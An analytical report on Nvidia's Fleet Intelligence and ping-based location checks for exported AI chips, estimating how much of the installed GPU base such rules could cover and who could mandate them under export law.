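Someone who has obtained a smuggled server has no contract with Nvidia to lose. Bloomberg reportedly found Nvidia Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center, and Gigabyte confirmed that the servers had first gone to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. If such servers left Malaysia before Nvidia released the timer, their new holder could just never install it. Nvidia would achieve little by blocking his access to its support portal, because another customer could give him any files he needed.

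The result could be different if the Malaysian customer had installed the timer first. The servers would fail their next location test in Shanghai, and the GPUs would slow down within 30 days. The holder would then try to reinstall the old firmware, and the rule would remain in force only if the board rejected it.

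## How does Nvidia's own location checking work?

Nvidia checks locations through Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that operators install on their own servers. The newest GPUs sign a statement of their identity and firmware, and an Nvidia official has said the software estimates location from network delay. The service cannot slow a GPU down, and Nvidia's public description does not mention any role for the HMC. Nvidia now requires some cloud companies to use the service.

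### From an optional dashboard to a requirement

In August 2025 Nvidia opposed proposals to put kill switches in exported chips. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that hackers would find a way to use them.

Four months later, news reports revealed that Nvidia had built software to locate its chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* cites people familiar with the feature, who said Nvidia had demonstrated it privately and would offer it as an optional update, first for Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia was also looking for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

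Nvidia's own announcement that month described the software as a maintenance tool. Operators could choose whether to install it, and would get a dashboard showing power use, hot spots and failing parts across all their data centers. Nvidia added that the software could not change how a GPU was configured, and that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. This is compatible with the news reports, because software can measure network delay without a tracking device in the chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also notes that delay-based tracking needs no kill switch or backdoor, but says Nvidia still worried about losing overseas customers' trust. China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned the company about possible backdoors.

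Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, free of charge. Lambda, an American neocloud, and IREN, an Australian one, had tried it early and given feedback.

The service stayed voluntary until November, when Nvidia reportedly made it a condition of partner status in Southeast Asia. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use it. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the press release, which describes a tool for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, runs export controls within the Commerce Department.

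Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, a small fraction of those in use. For comparison, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Nvidia's announcement did not name the companies affected, though Moran (2026), in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*, suggests that IREN and the Dutch company Nebius could be among them. Nvidia also did not give a start date or explain how it would verify locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It disclosed no penalties either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed the service among the company's measures against diversion in his prepared testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on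 3 December, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*.

### From the agent to a pass or fail

The best-documented part of the service is its integrity check, which Nvidia described when it released the product:

1. The operator installs the agent, a small program, on each GPU server and enrols the server with the service.
2. The agent reads data about the server, its GPUs, NVLink and the network, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud.
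3. For the integrity check, the agent requests measurements from the GPU. The GPU signs them, and a certificate on the device ties the signature to Nvidia's root of trust.
4. The agent sends this signed evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
5. The attestation service compares the evidence with reference values that Nvidia produces when it builds each version of the GPU's firmware.
6. If the values match, the GPU passes. The result appears on the operator's dashboard. The check runs daily, and the operator can also start one at any time.

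Passing the check means that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running firmware that Nvidia recognises, but it does not show which country the GPU is in. Nvidia does not mention network delay in its account of the check, and its documentation overview lists inventory, integrity and health monitoring but not location.

The dashboard sorts servers into "compute zones", which are groups that the operator has enrolled at the same physical or cloud site. This wording suggests that the operator supplies the site when it enrols a server. If so, the dashboard shows where the operator claims the server is. That is enough for finding an overheating machine, but an auditor would need a measurement of the server's location.

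Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so customers can see what it collects. An operator could also use the code to build an altered agent that sends false readings. The GPU's signature would protect the integrity check from such an agent, but it does not cover ordinary telemetry such as temperature or power.

The difference is greatest for Hopper GPUs, which the service monitors but does not attest. A neocloud that enrols a server with eight H100s and later sells it to a smuggler might be able to keep an altered agent running on an ordinary computer, reporting the old serial numbers and believable temperatures. With Blackwell or Vera Rubin GPUs, the daily check should expose this because the substitute computer could not produce the signatures. Ampere GPUs are not on the list of supported generations.

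### Turning milliseconds into kilometres

The timed ping that CNAS proposes needs reference computers, often called landmarks, at known places. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), citing the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes a system with several landmarks around the world. The Nvidia official quoted by TRT World described a similar idea, in which the landmarks are servers run by Nvidia.

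The calculation is short. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

maximum distance in kilometres = 300 × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2

For example, suppose a landmark in Singapore sends a message to a server in a data center just across the border in southern Malaysia and receives the reply 4 milliseconds later. The server can be no more than 600 kilometres away. It is actually much closer, but routers and indirect cables add delay.

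If someone moved the server to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, a round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds even at the speed of light, and no change to the server's software or network settings could reduce that to four milliseconds.

| Fastest reply to Singapore | Maximum distance | Could the server be in Hainan, about 2,000 km away? | Could it be in Shanghai? |
|---|---|---|---|
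| 4 ms | 600 km | No | No |
| 12 ms | 1,800 km | No | No |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | Yes | No |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | Yes | Yes |

These limits are generous because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum. In the 4-millisecond example, a signal that stays in fibre can cover at most 400 kilometres each way. A cautious regulator would still use the vacuum speed, since a radio link could be faster than fibre over part of the route.

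A fast reply is strong evidence that the server is nearby, but a slow one may only reflect a detour in the network. Repeating the test many times and keeping the fastest result can reduce this problem. If even the fastest result is slow, the operator has failed to prove that the server is nearby, but this does not prove that it has left.

The method is also better at showing that a server is outside China than at showing which country it is in. A 600-kilometre circle around Singapore includes much of peninsular Malaysia and part of Indonesia. More landmarks would narrow the area, because the server must be within range of all of them. Servers near borders would still be hard to place. For example, ruling out southern China for a data center in northern Vietnam would require a landmark very close by. The 30-day rule requires proof of the country, but proof that the server is outside prohibited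 countries might have to be enough.

*Location Verification for AI Chips* is an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington research group. It describes the method as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and still precise enough for export controls.

Signing the reply also takes time, which the formula counts as distance. If a GPU took 20 milliseconds to sign, the limit would grow by 3,000 kilometres, making the Singapore test nearly useless. Nvidia could subtract the usual signing time, but then anyone who found a way to sign faster could make a GPU appear closer than it was.

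### Which machine answered?

A ping measures the distance to whatever computer replies. If Nvidia times the agent's reply and collects the GPU's signed evidence separately, an operator could put a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer the pings. That computer would forward each request for evidence to the real GPUs in Shanghai and pass the signed evidence back. Nvidia would receive a quick reply and genuine evidence that appeared to come from the same server.

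To prevent this, the GPU itself would have to take part in the timed exchange. The landmark would send a random number, and the GPU would have to return it in a signed reply before the time ran out. TRT World reports that Nvidia's feature relies on the GPU's confidential-computing functions, which include attestation, so Nvidia may well have combined attestation with the timed exchange. It has not published enough detail to show whether it has, and an outside auditor should ask about this first.

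Even a well-designed exchange depends on the GPU's key staying secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access could extract it. The holder of a diverted GPU could then put the key in another machine near the landmark and answer every test from there. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, and a working system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of GPUs as they age.

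So the items of information in such a system deserve quite different amounts of trust:

| Information | Source | How a dishonest operator might falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware of a Blackwell or Vera Rubin GPU | The GPU's signature | Extract the GPU's key |
| Identity of a Hopper GPU | The agent | Alter the agent |
| Temperature, power and utilisation | The agent | Alter the agent |
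| Site shown on the dashboard | Probably the operator, at enrolment | Enter the wrong site |
| Distance from a landmark | Response time | Have a closer machine answer |

### Pings compared with inspections

Physical inspection is the alternative to measuring delay. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared ways of verifying chip locations to enforce export controls in *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study. They judged ping-based verification and physical inspection the best methods, according to *Export Controls*, CSET's overview of its work on the subject. A companion cost-benefit analysis found that pings were more cost-effective than inspections. CSET concluded that the most effective system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections.

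Pings are less accurate than inspections but more cost-effective. An inspector in front of a server knows which country he is in, while a ping gives only a radius around a landmark. But once the landmarks and software exist, testing one more server costs very little, whereas every inspection requires a trained person to travel. A daily test also leaves much less time to move a server unnoticed than an occasional visit does.

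Another IAPS paper, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggests using delay measurements first and following up on any anomaly with a video call or a visit. A video call is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, for instance with AI-generated footage. The paper also notes that delay checks reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because the chips aren't switched on.

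That gap can be long. Huang told the Senate committee that servers often stay in boxes at data centers for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, according to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). A smuggler who ships the boxes onward during that time avoids Fleet Intelligence.

Nvidia says it will keep making its own checks at customers' sites after shipment, which could cover the boxes, but these also need the customer's cooperation. According to Tom's Hardware, shortly before the November mandate Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, by saying that Nvidia had studied all its deployments and "counted every one". In December he told senators that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's checks and seemed unwilling to let it see every box. Nvidia's general counsel then put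 the company on a no-sale list.

CSET's ranking supports ping-based checks in general, but how much it applies to Fleet Intelligence depends on details Nvidia has not disclosed, most importantly whether the GPU signs the timed reply.

### A server that leaves Malaysia

For example, a Malaysian neocloud might receive an HGX server with eight Blackwell GPUs, install the agent and enrol the server. The GPUs pass their integrity check, and a landmark in Singapore gets a fast reply. After 20 days, the neocloud secretly sells the server, and the buyer ships it to Shanghai and wipes its drives.

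Replacing the operating system removes the agent. Nvidia sees that eight GPUs have stopped reporting, which would also happen if the server had broken down, gone into storage or lost its internet connection. The GPUs still run at full speed in Shanghai, because the agent only read data from them.

Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia could see its chips appear in places where they are not allowed. For that to happen, a holder in Shanghai would have to install the agent and connect it to Nvidia's cloud, and he has a strong reason not to. A more realistic signal is a GPU that stops reporting. A complete list of delivered GPUs is therefore as important as the location test, because someone has to notice which ones are missing and ask why.

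It is unclear whether Nvidia would be the one to notice. Tom's Hardware reported in early November that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. The press release also describes customers proving the location of their products to BIS, which suggests that the operator would present the results during an audit. Operators can already download fleet reports that show each GPU's integrity status. A BIS official who received such a report from the neocloud would have to trust that nobody had edited it, so getting the results directly from Nvidia would be safer.

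Someone would then have to act, because Fleet Intelligence has no automatic penalty like the slowdown in the 30-day rule. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an imperfect check is worth having, because an early warning lets BIS investigate sooner and raises a smuggler's risk of getting caught. This seems right for a neocloud with a business to protect, but a shell company may have closed before anyone investigates.

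The check also does not identify who is using a GPU. A Chinese company could rent the same eight GPUs over the internet while they stayed in Malaysia and passed every test. The Commerce Department addressed that problem in separate rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

### Why the HMC has no part in it

Fleet Intelligence runs inside the server's operating system, as do all the tools that Nvidia lists the agent as using to collect readings and request attestations. Nvidia doesn't mention the host BMC or the HMC in its description. On an HGX board, the HMC's only connection with the service is that it helps deliver the GPU firmware that the integrity check later measures.

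This made the retrofit much easier. AI Frontiers had argued in May 2025 that Nvidia could add delay-based checks to existing chips with just a firmware update. Nvidia chose an even simpler method. An operator can install the agent without a new HMC package, a host BMC login or help from Dell or Lenovo, and can remove it just as easily.

Nvidia's location checking depends little on its move into boards and racks. The root of trust that signs the evidence is in the GPU, so the service could work in much the same way if Nvidia sold only GPU modules and server makers designed the rest of the system. Nvidia can put pressure on operators to run the agent because a neocloud that refuses may have trouble buying more GPUs. This pressure comes from Nvidia's market position and would weaken if customers could easily buy comparable GPUs elsewhere.

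If the HMC did the agent's job, it could still relay attestations over the management network after the Shanghai buyer wiped the server's drives. But he could leave that network unplugged, so the GPUs would still need a limit that applies when no proof arrives, as in the 30-day rule.

Nvidia would find it awkward to explain firmware that slowed GPUs after a missed location check. It has told customers and the Chinese government that its GPUs contain no kill switch, and it has designed Fleet Intelligence so that customers can confirm the agent only reads data. Such firmware would not switch the GPUs off, but many customers would probably not care about the difference.

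## How much of the installed base could Nvidia reach?

On rough assumptions, a rule like the 30-day one could cover from 4 percent to about half of the world's AI computing power. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many operators would install the rule. Nvidia's existing location checks cover about 1 percent of the data-center GPUs it has sold in recent years.

### Five shares multiplied together

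Coverage is the part of the installed base on which a rule actually works. It is the product of five shares:

coverage = Nvidia's share × suitable hardware × installed × checked × untampered

- *Nvidia's share* is the part of the world's AI computing power that runs on Nvidia GPUs.
- *Suitable hardware* is the part of those GPUs with the component the rule needs, such as an HMC or a GPU that can sign attestations.
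- *Installed* is the part of the suitable hardware whose operators install the rule.
- *Checked* is the part of those machines that stay connected to Nvidia or a regulator, or that someone inspects.
- *Untampered* is the part of the checked machines on which nobody has defeated the rule.

Each share is a fraction of the machines left after the previous step. An operator that agrees to install the rule will probably also keep its machines online, so the checked share should be higher among its machines than among Nvidia GPUs in general.

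The checked share matters less for the 30-day rule than for Fleet Intelligence, because the timer would still slow a disconnected GPU.

### Counting GPUs and counting computing power

The best public figures come from *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI. It estimates shipments from companies' revenue, reported prices and occasional disclosures, then converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by comparing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit calculations with that of Nvidia's H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, and an H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia made for China, counts as 0.15. Real performance can differ from these peak speeds.

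Epoch's estimates covering the start of 2022 to October 2025 add up to about 9.5 million Nvidia GPUs, with the combined computing power of 11.4 million H100s.

| Generation | GPUs | Share of GPUs | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100, A800) | 1.0 million | 11% | 3% |
| Hopper (H100, H200, H800, H20) | 5.9 million | 62% | 41% |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 2.5 million | 27% | 56% |

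The H20 makes up 16 percent of the GPUs but only 2 percent of the computing power. A regulator worried about very large training runs would care most about computing power, but one trying to find smuggled servers would also need the number of GPUs, because someone has to account for each machine.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell GPU separately, so the Blackwell figure is equivalent to 3 million GPUs. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs. With Nvidia's figures, Blackwell would be about 31 percent of the GPUs and 62 percent of the computing power. Anyone who asks Nvidia for a number of GPUs should specify whether they want whole GPUs or individual pieces of silicon counted.

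Epoch's database only approximates the installed base, because it counts chips that are ready to install, including some that are not yet running, and does not subtract retired ones.

### Which hardware qualifies

Nvidia's chips account for about 63 percent of the computing power in the database, Google's for 17 percent, Amazon's for 10 percent, AMD's for 6 percent and Huawei's for 4 percent. Epoch estimates that makers left out of these figures account for less than 10 percent of the world total. If they had a full 10 percent, Nvidia's share would drop to about 57 percent.

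The share of Nvidia's hardware that is suitable depends on the rule. A rule in the HMC could in principle run on the eight-GPU boards of the Hopper and Blackwell generations and on NVL72 compute trays. Those two generations account for 97 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's GPUs, but some Hopper GPUs are on plug-in cards or four-GPU boards that may have no HMC, and no public data show how many. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the DGX H100, an eight-GPU server, as an example of the most common configurations, so most H100s are probably on eight-GPU boards.

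The picture is clearer for Blackwell. According to Epoch AI, most of these GPUs are in NVL72 racks, whose trays have HMCs.

A rule that relies on attestation through Fleet Intelligence would cover only Blackwell and newer GPUs, which account for 56 percent of the installed base's computing power but only 27 percent of its GPUs. IFP, a Washington think tank, found in December 2025 that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters, including the top seven, mainly used Hopper chips, which predate Blackwell and so would fall outside the rule.

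### Who would have to install it

Nvidia has never released a governance update, so there are no data on how many operators would install one. The next best evidence is who owns the GPUs, because a hyperscaler, a neocloud and a smuggler would respond differently.

Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, Meta for 13 percent, Amazon and Google for 9 percent each, and Oracle for 7 or 8 percent. Together they made up nearly 60 percent, though growth among other customers reduced their share to slightly over half in the quarter that ended in January 2026. If all five refused the 30-day rule, at least half of the computing power Nvidia has recently sold would be out of its reach. Their decisions would probably affect the total more than those of all the neoclouds combined.

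Much less is known about the other half. Epoch AI estimates the holdings of xAI and of Chinese customers separately but has no full breakdown of the rest, which includes most neoclouds. It calculates this group's holdings mainly by subtraction, so errors in its other estimates affect this one. In April 2026, Epoch corrected an error that had inflated its estimate for the group by around 1 million H100e, about 5 percent of the world total.

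Chinese companies that bought GPUs legally are also unlikely to install an American location rule. Nvidia sold about 1.7 million A800, H800 and H20 chips, which it designed to comply with the export rules of the time. They make up 18 percent of its GPUs but only 3 percent of the total computing power. A rule against diversion would not need to reach these chips, because Nvidia was allowed to send them to China.

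Nobody has published figures for the checked and untampered shares either. Nvidia has not said how many sites it visits after shipment, and a visit does not guarantee that the machines are real. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that American prosecutors allege a smuggling ring used replica servers to deceive inspectors. If so, a count of inspected servers would have included the replicas.

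### An illustrative calculation

The table below works out coverage for the 30-day rule on the installed base of October 2025. Only Nvidia's share and parts of the hardware share are based on data. The other values are guesses, chosen to show how the shares combine.

| Share | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share | 55% | 65% | Epoch's estimates, with some allowance for error |
| Suitable hardware | 55% | 95% | Low: Blackwell only. High: Blackwell and Hopper, less a guess for GPUs without an HMC |
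| Installed | 30% | 90% | No data |
| Checked | 50% | 95% | No data |
| Untampered | 80% | 98% | No data |
| **Coverage of the world's AI computing power** | **4%** | **52%** | Product of the five shares |

As a share of Nvidia's own computing power, the result is between 7 and 80 percent.

Refusals have the largest effect on coverage. If only 30 percent of the suitable hardware received the rule and every other share stayed at its high value, coverage would fall from 52 to 17 percent. Limiting the rule to Blackwell instead would lower coverage to 30 percent. The share of suitable hardware that would receive the rule is a guess, but the ownership figures make it a reasonable one, because refusals by five large customers could cause most of the drop to 17 percent.

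In the low case, coverage is even lower by number of GPUs. Blackwell's share of Nvidia's GPUs is about half its share of their computing power, so the rule would cover only about 3 percent of Nvidia's GPUs.

### The 100,000 monitored GPUs

Nvidia's only published figure for a working check is more than 100,000 GPUs under Fleet Intelligence, as of November 2026. That is about 1 percent of the 9.5 million GPUs Epoch estimated as of October 2025. The real share is lower because Nvidia has shipped many more GPUs since then.

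Measured by computing power, the monitored GPUs would make up about 0.9 percent of the same total if they were all H100s, and 2.2 percent if they were all B200s. Nvidia has not published the mix, so it is also unclear how many of these GPUs the service can attest.

Peddie reports in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles* that Nvidia delivers over 1,000 racks a week. If these are 72-GPU racks, Nvidia ships 100,000 GPUs about every ten days. The number of monitored GPUs would have to grow very quickly just to remain the same share of the installed base.

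The new requirement for neoclouds outside the United States should extend Nvidia's reach, but it leaves out American hyperscalers and neoclouds, which probably own most of the installed base. Nvidia has also not specified which chip generations neoclouds must enrol, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). If it excludes older ones, a neocloud could comply while most of its servers remained unmonitored.

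### What falls outside

Many data-center GPUs are cards that plug into an ordinary server slot, without an HGX board. Epoch leaves one of these, Nvidia's cheaper L40, out of its count because so little sales information exists. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 to 3 billion in 2023, compared with about $39 billion for all of Nvidia's data-center computing products in its closest financial year. Epoch also leaves out gaming cards, which some AI developers use. There are therefore more than 9.5 million Nvidia GPUs that can run AI work, which lowers the share that Nvidia could reach.

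**Older boards.** Fleet Intelligence does not support Ampere GPUs, and it is unclear whether their boards have an HMC. These GPUs account for only 3 percent of computing power, but people still use them. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counts 15,327 mentions of the A100 in research papers, more than the 9,823 for the H100 and H200 together. Papers reflect use at universities more than in large commercial clusters, so the counts are evidence that A100s are still running, but not that they matter for the largest models.

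**Other companies' accelerators.** Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of its own TPU chips, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that TPU shipments reached about 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Nvidia cannot update these chips. A government could set the same rule for Google, but Google would have to implement it separately. Chinese accelerators are even harder to reach, although Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

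Location rules also miss people who rent GPUs remotely. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, refers to reports of Chinese developers remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

Diverted servers are also outside Nvidia's reach, and they are the ones an export rule most needs to cover.

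### How many GPUs have smugglers diverted?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. The median is 660,000 H100e, which would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The range is equal to 3 to 14 percent of Nvidia's cumulative shipments to October 2025, and the median to 6 percent. Including shipments from the rest of the year would lower these percentages slightly.

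Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips, close to the bottom of the estimated range. Anything above that is an inference about undetected smuggling, so the upper end is very uncertain.

The estimate cited earlier, of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025, is compatible with this range. They would amount to 450,000 H100e if all were H100s and about 1.1 million if all were B200s.

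Smuggling may also show up in trade records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports for the same trade. An eight-GPU H100 server typically costs about $35,000 per GPU, so the $3.2 billion gap would be worth about 90,000 GPUs. The gap does not prove smuggling, because trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, and it covers only one route.

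Individual cases can be large. Prosecutors in the replica case allege that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the ring diverted about $510 million of equipment to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

Nvidia disputes some of this but no longer denies that smuggling happens. Huang had previously said there was no evidence of diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He blamed companies several sales removed from Nvidia and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything.

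Huang also rejected the best-known allegation, that Nvidia's former customer Megaspeed, in Singapore, smuggled chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof of this, although both Nvidia and the Justice Department were still investigating. Their findings could change the diversion estimates considerably. Megaspeed made $13.3 billion worth of deals involving Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025, according to Reuters figures in Exame's *Jensen Huang diz ao Senado que chips da Nvidia podem estar sendo* (2026). Some of these deals may overlap, so we cannot use the total to work out how many GPUs the company received.

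Huang gave the senators no figure for the total, so there is no Nvidia estimate to compare with Epoch's range. Nvidia might not be able to produce a good one, since Huang described the supply chain as too complicated to track. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared Nvidia's controls to those of a company that makes chips for video games after a closed session with its general counsel. Mast was criticising Nvidia, so his comparison is not neutral evidence, but a firm with a complete record of its GPUs could easily have answered him.

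Even the bottom of Epoch's range, 290,000 H100e, is larger than the number of GPUs under Fleet Intelligence. It would be about 115,000 GPUs if every smuggled GPU were a Blackwell, and more than twice as many if most were Hoppers.

### As racks outnumber older servers

Old servers tend to stay in use while new racks quickly outnumber them. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which means about two thirds of the year-end total was less than a year old. Epoch assumes that a GPU lasts three to six years, so many of the H100s that Nvidia sold in 2023 could still be running in 2028.

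Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Suppose Nvidia's sales grew at that rate until September 2026, all its new GPUs were as fast as a B200, and nobody retired an old one. Nvidia's installed base would then be about 28 million H100e in 16 million GPUs.

| Share with Blackwell or newer GPUs | By number of GPUs | By computing power |
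|---|---|---|
| October 2025, from Epoch's estimates | 27% | 56% |
| September 2026, illustrative projection | 57% | 82% |

In this projection, Hopper GPUs provide 17 percent of the computing power but make up 37 percent of the GPUs. Their share of GPUs would be higher if many of the new ones were Rubins, because Nvidia would have needed fewer new GPUs to supply the same computing power. New H200 sales to China would also raise it.

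A larger share of suitable hardware may add little coverage. In the low case of the earlier calculation, raising that share from 55 to 82 percent increases coverage from 4 to 5 percent. The new racks would make a larger difference if Nvidia shipped them with the rule already installed, because operators would no longer have to accept an update. This would apply only to new products, so it would not be a retrofit.

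Because the world's computing power is growing fast, the percentage covered could rise steadily while the number of machines outside the rule stayed the same. A smuggler's old H100 servers become a smaller share of the total each year, but they remain just as fast.

### High coverage in the wrong places

Suppose diverted machines hold 6 percent of Nvidia's computing power, in line with Epoch's median, and everyone else holds 94 percent. If the rule works on 95 percent of the legitimate machines and on none of the diverted ones, then:

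total coverage = 0.94 × 95% + 0.06 × 0% = 89%

The share of Nvidia's computing power covered by the rule mostly reflects whether large, honest customers cooperate. Nvidia could truthfully report 89 percent coverage even if the rule had slowed no smuggled GPUs. Getting the rule to work on half of the diverted machines would be a remarkable success, but it would raise coverage by only three points, to 92 percent.

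Because ownership is concentrated, the share of the installed base that Nvidia reaches can be a poor measure of how much diversion it prevents. The five largest hyperscalers held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That figure includes chips they designed themselves as well as Nvidia's. Agreements with a few of these companies would raise coverage faster than anything else Nvidia could do, but their data centers are already easy to find and inspect. Checking a few thousand GPUs at a new reseller in Malaysia would barely change the percentage but might prevent far more diversion.

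The comparison would be different for a rule on the size of training runs, because such a rule would target the hyperscalers and their largest customers, who have the most computing power. Coverage by computing power is then close to the right measure, although it has to include Google's TPUs and Amazon's own chips.

For a rule against diversion, a better measure would be coverage among machines at high risk, taken before any are diverted. The Commerce Department has named Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher-than-normal risk, Martin reports. Nvidia could publish how many GPUs it and its server makers have shipped to each country, and how many of those have passed a signed location check in the past 30 days. Epoch has begun to estimate countries' shares from customs records, which could provide an outside check on the number shipped, but only Nvidia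 or the operators could supply the number that passed.

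## Who could order Nvidia to enforce a rule?

The US government has the clearest power over Nvidia, an American company that needs export licences to ship its best chips to many countries. But it can set terms for future shipments much more easily than for servers already exported. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach to the annual defence bill, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. It would not require the slowdown in the 30-day rule.

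### Contracts, licences and statutes

Nvidia can set a rule itself as a condition of sale, as it did when it required neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It doesn't need an agency's approval, and it can make the condition cover every GPU a customer owns, including old ones. But Nvidia can relax the condition for a valued customer or drop it, and a company that bought its servers from a reseller may never have agreed to it.

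The 30-day rule is an example of an export-licence condition. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, could approve a shipment on the condition that the servers carry the timer. The exporter would then have to get the timer from Nvidia or lose the sale. This works only where a shipment needs a licence. According to the law firm Katten's summary, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil began to need one in November 2026. Most servers already in those countries probably arrived without a licence, so Commerce has no licence conditions to tighten for them.

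Congress could go further and pass a statute ordering Nvidia to write and sign a restriction for GPUs already in use, including those in the United States. Operators would still have to install it. Congress could threaten them with penalties, but these would have little effect on someone holding a smuggled server in Shanghai.

| Source of authority | Who decides | Reach over hardware already sold |
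|---|---|---|
| Sales condition | Nvidia | Works if the owner still wants something from Nvidia |
| Export-licence condition | Commerce | Mainly when the owner resells the hardware, moves it to another country or changes its use |
| Statute | Congress | As far as Congress chooses, but operators must install any update |

### What the Chip Security Act covers

Bill Huizenga, a Republican representative from Michigan, offered a full version of the Act on 28 June as an amendment to the House's defence bill (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Lawmakers have since revised the wording, but people familiar with the talks told the journalist Maggie Eastland that the changes were minimal.

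The June version applies to any "integrated circuit, computer, or other product" in certain export-control classes, if its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. The main classes are 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. The rule would therefore cover both GPUs and finished servers. It would almost certainly cover the HGX baseboard too, since the text also refers to "electronic assemblies", though it doesn't name the board. The June version excludes CPUs and chips that mainly route network traffic, so Nvidia's Grace CPUs and probably its NVLink switches would need no check of their own.

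An NVL72 rack contains covered GPUs and is itself a covered product. Commerce would have to decide whether one successful check on the rack is enough, even though an operator could sell a single tray.

The Act would require the product to have a security mechanism, but leaves Commerce to work out which companies are responsible. It exempts companies that only manufacture chips for others, such as Taiwan's TSMC. Nvidia designs its chips, so Commerce could make Nvidia responsible. Commerce could also make whoever exports the server responsible. Dell, for example, would then need a mechanism for its machines and might well ask Nvidia for one.

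### Inspections, statements and pings

The June version accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- **Inspections:** periodic audits or inventories at the approved site.
- **Company statements:** periodic confirmation that all the products are accounted for. The statement must come from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable. An American company must also certify that it keeps continuous control of the hardware, including repairs and disposal.
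- **Pings:** timed signals to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
- **Other methods:** anything that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the product.

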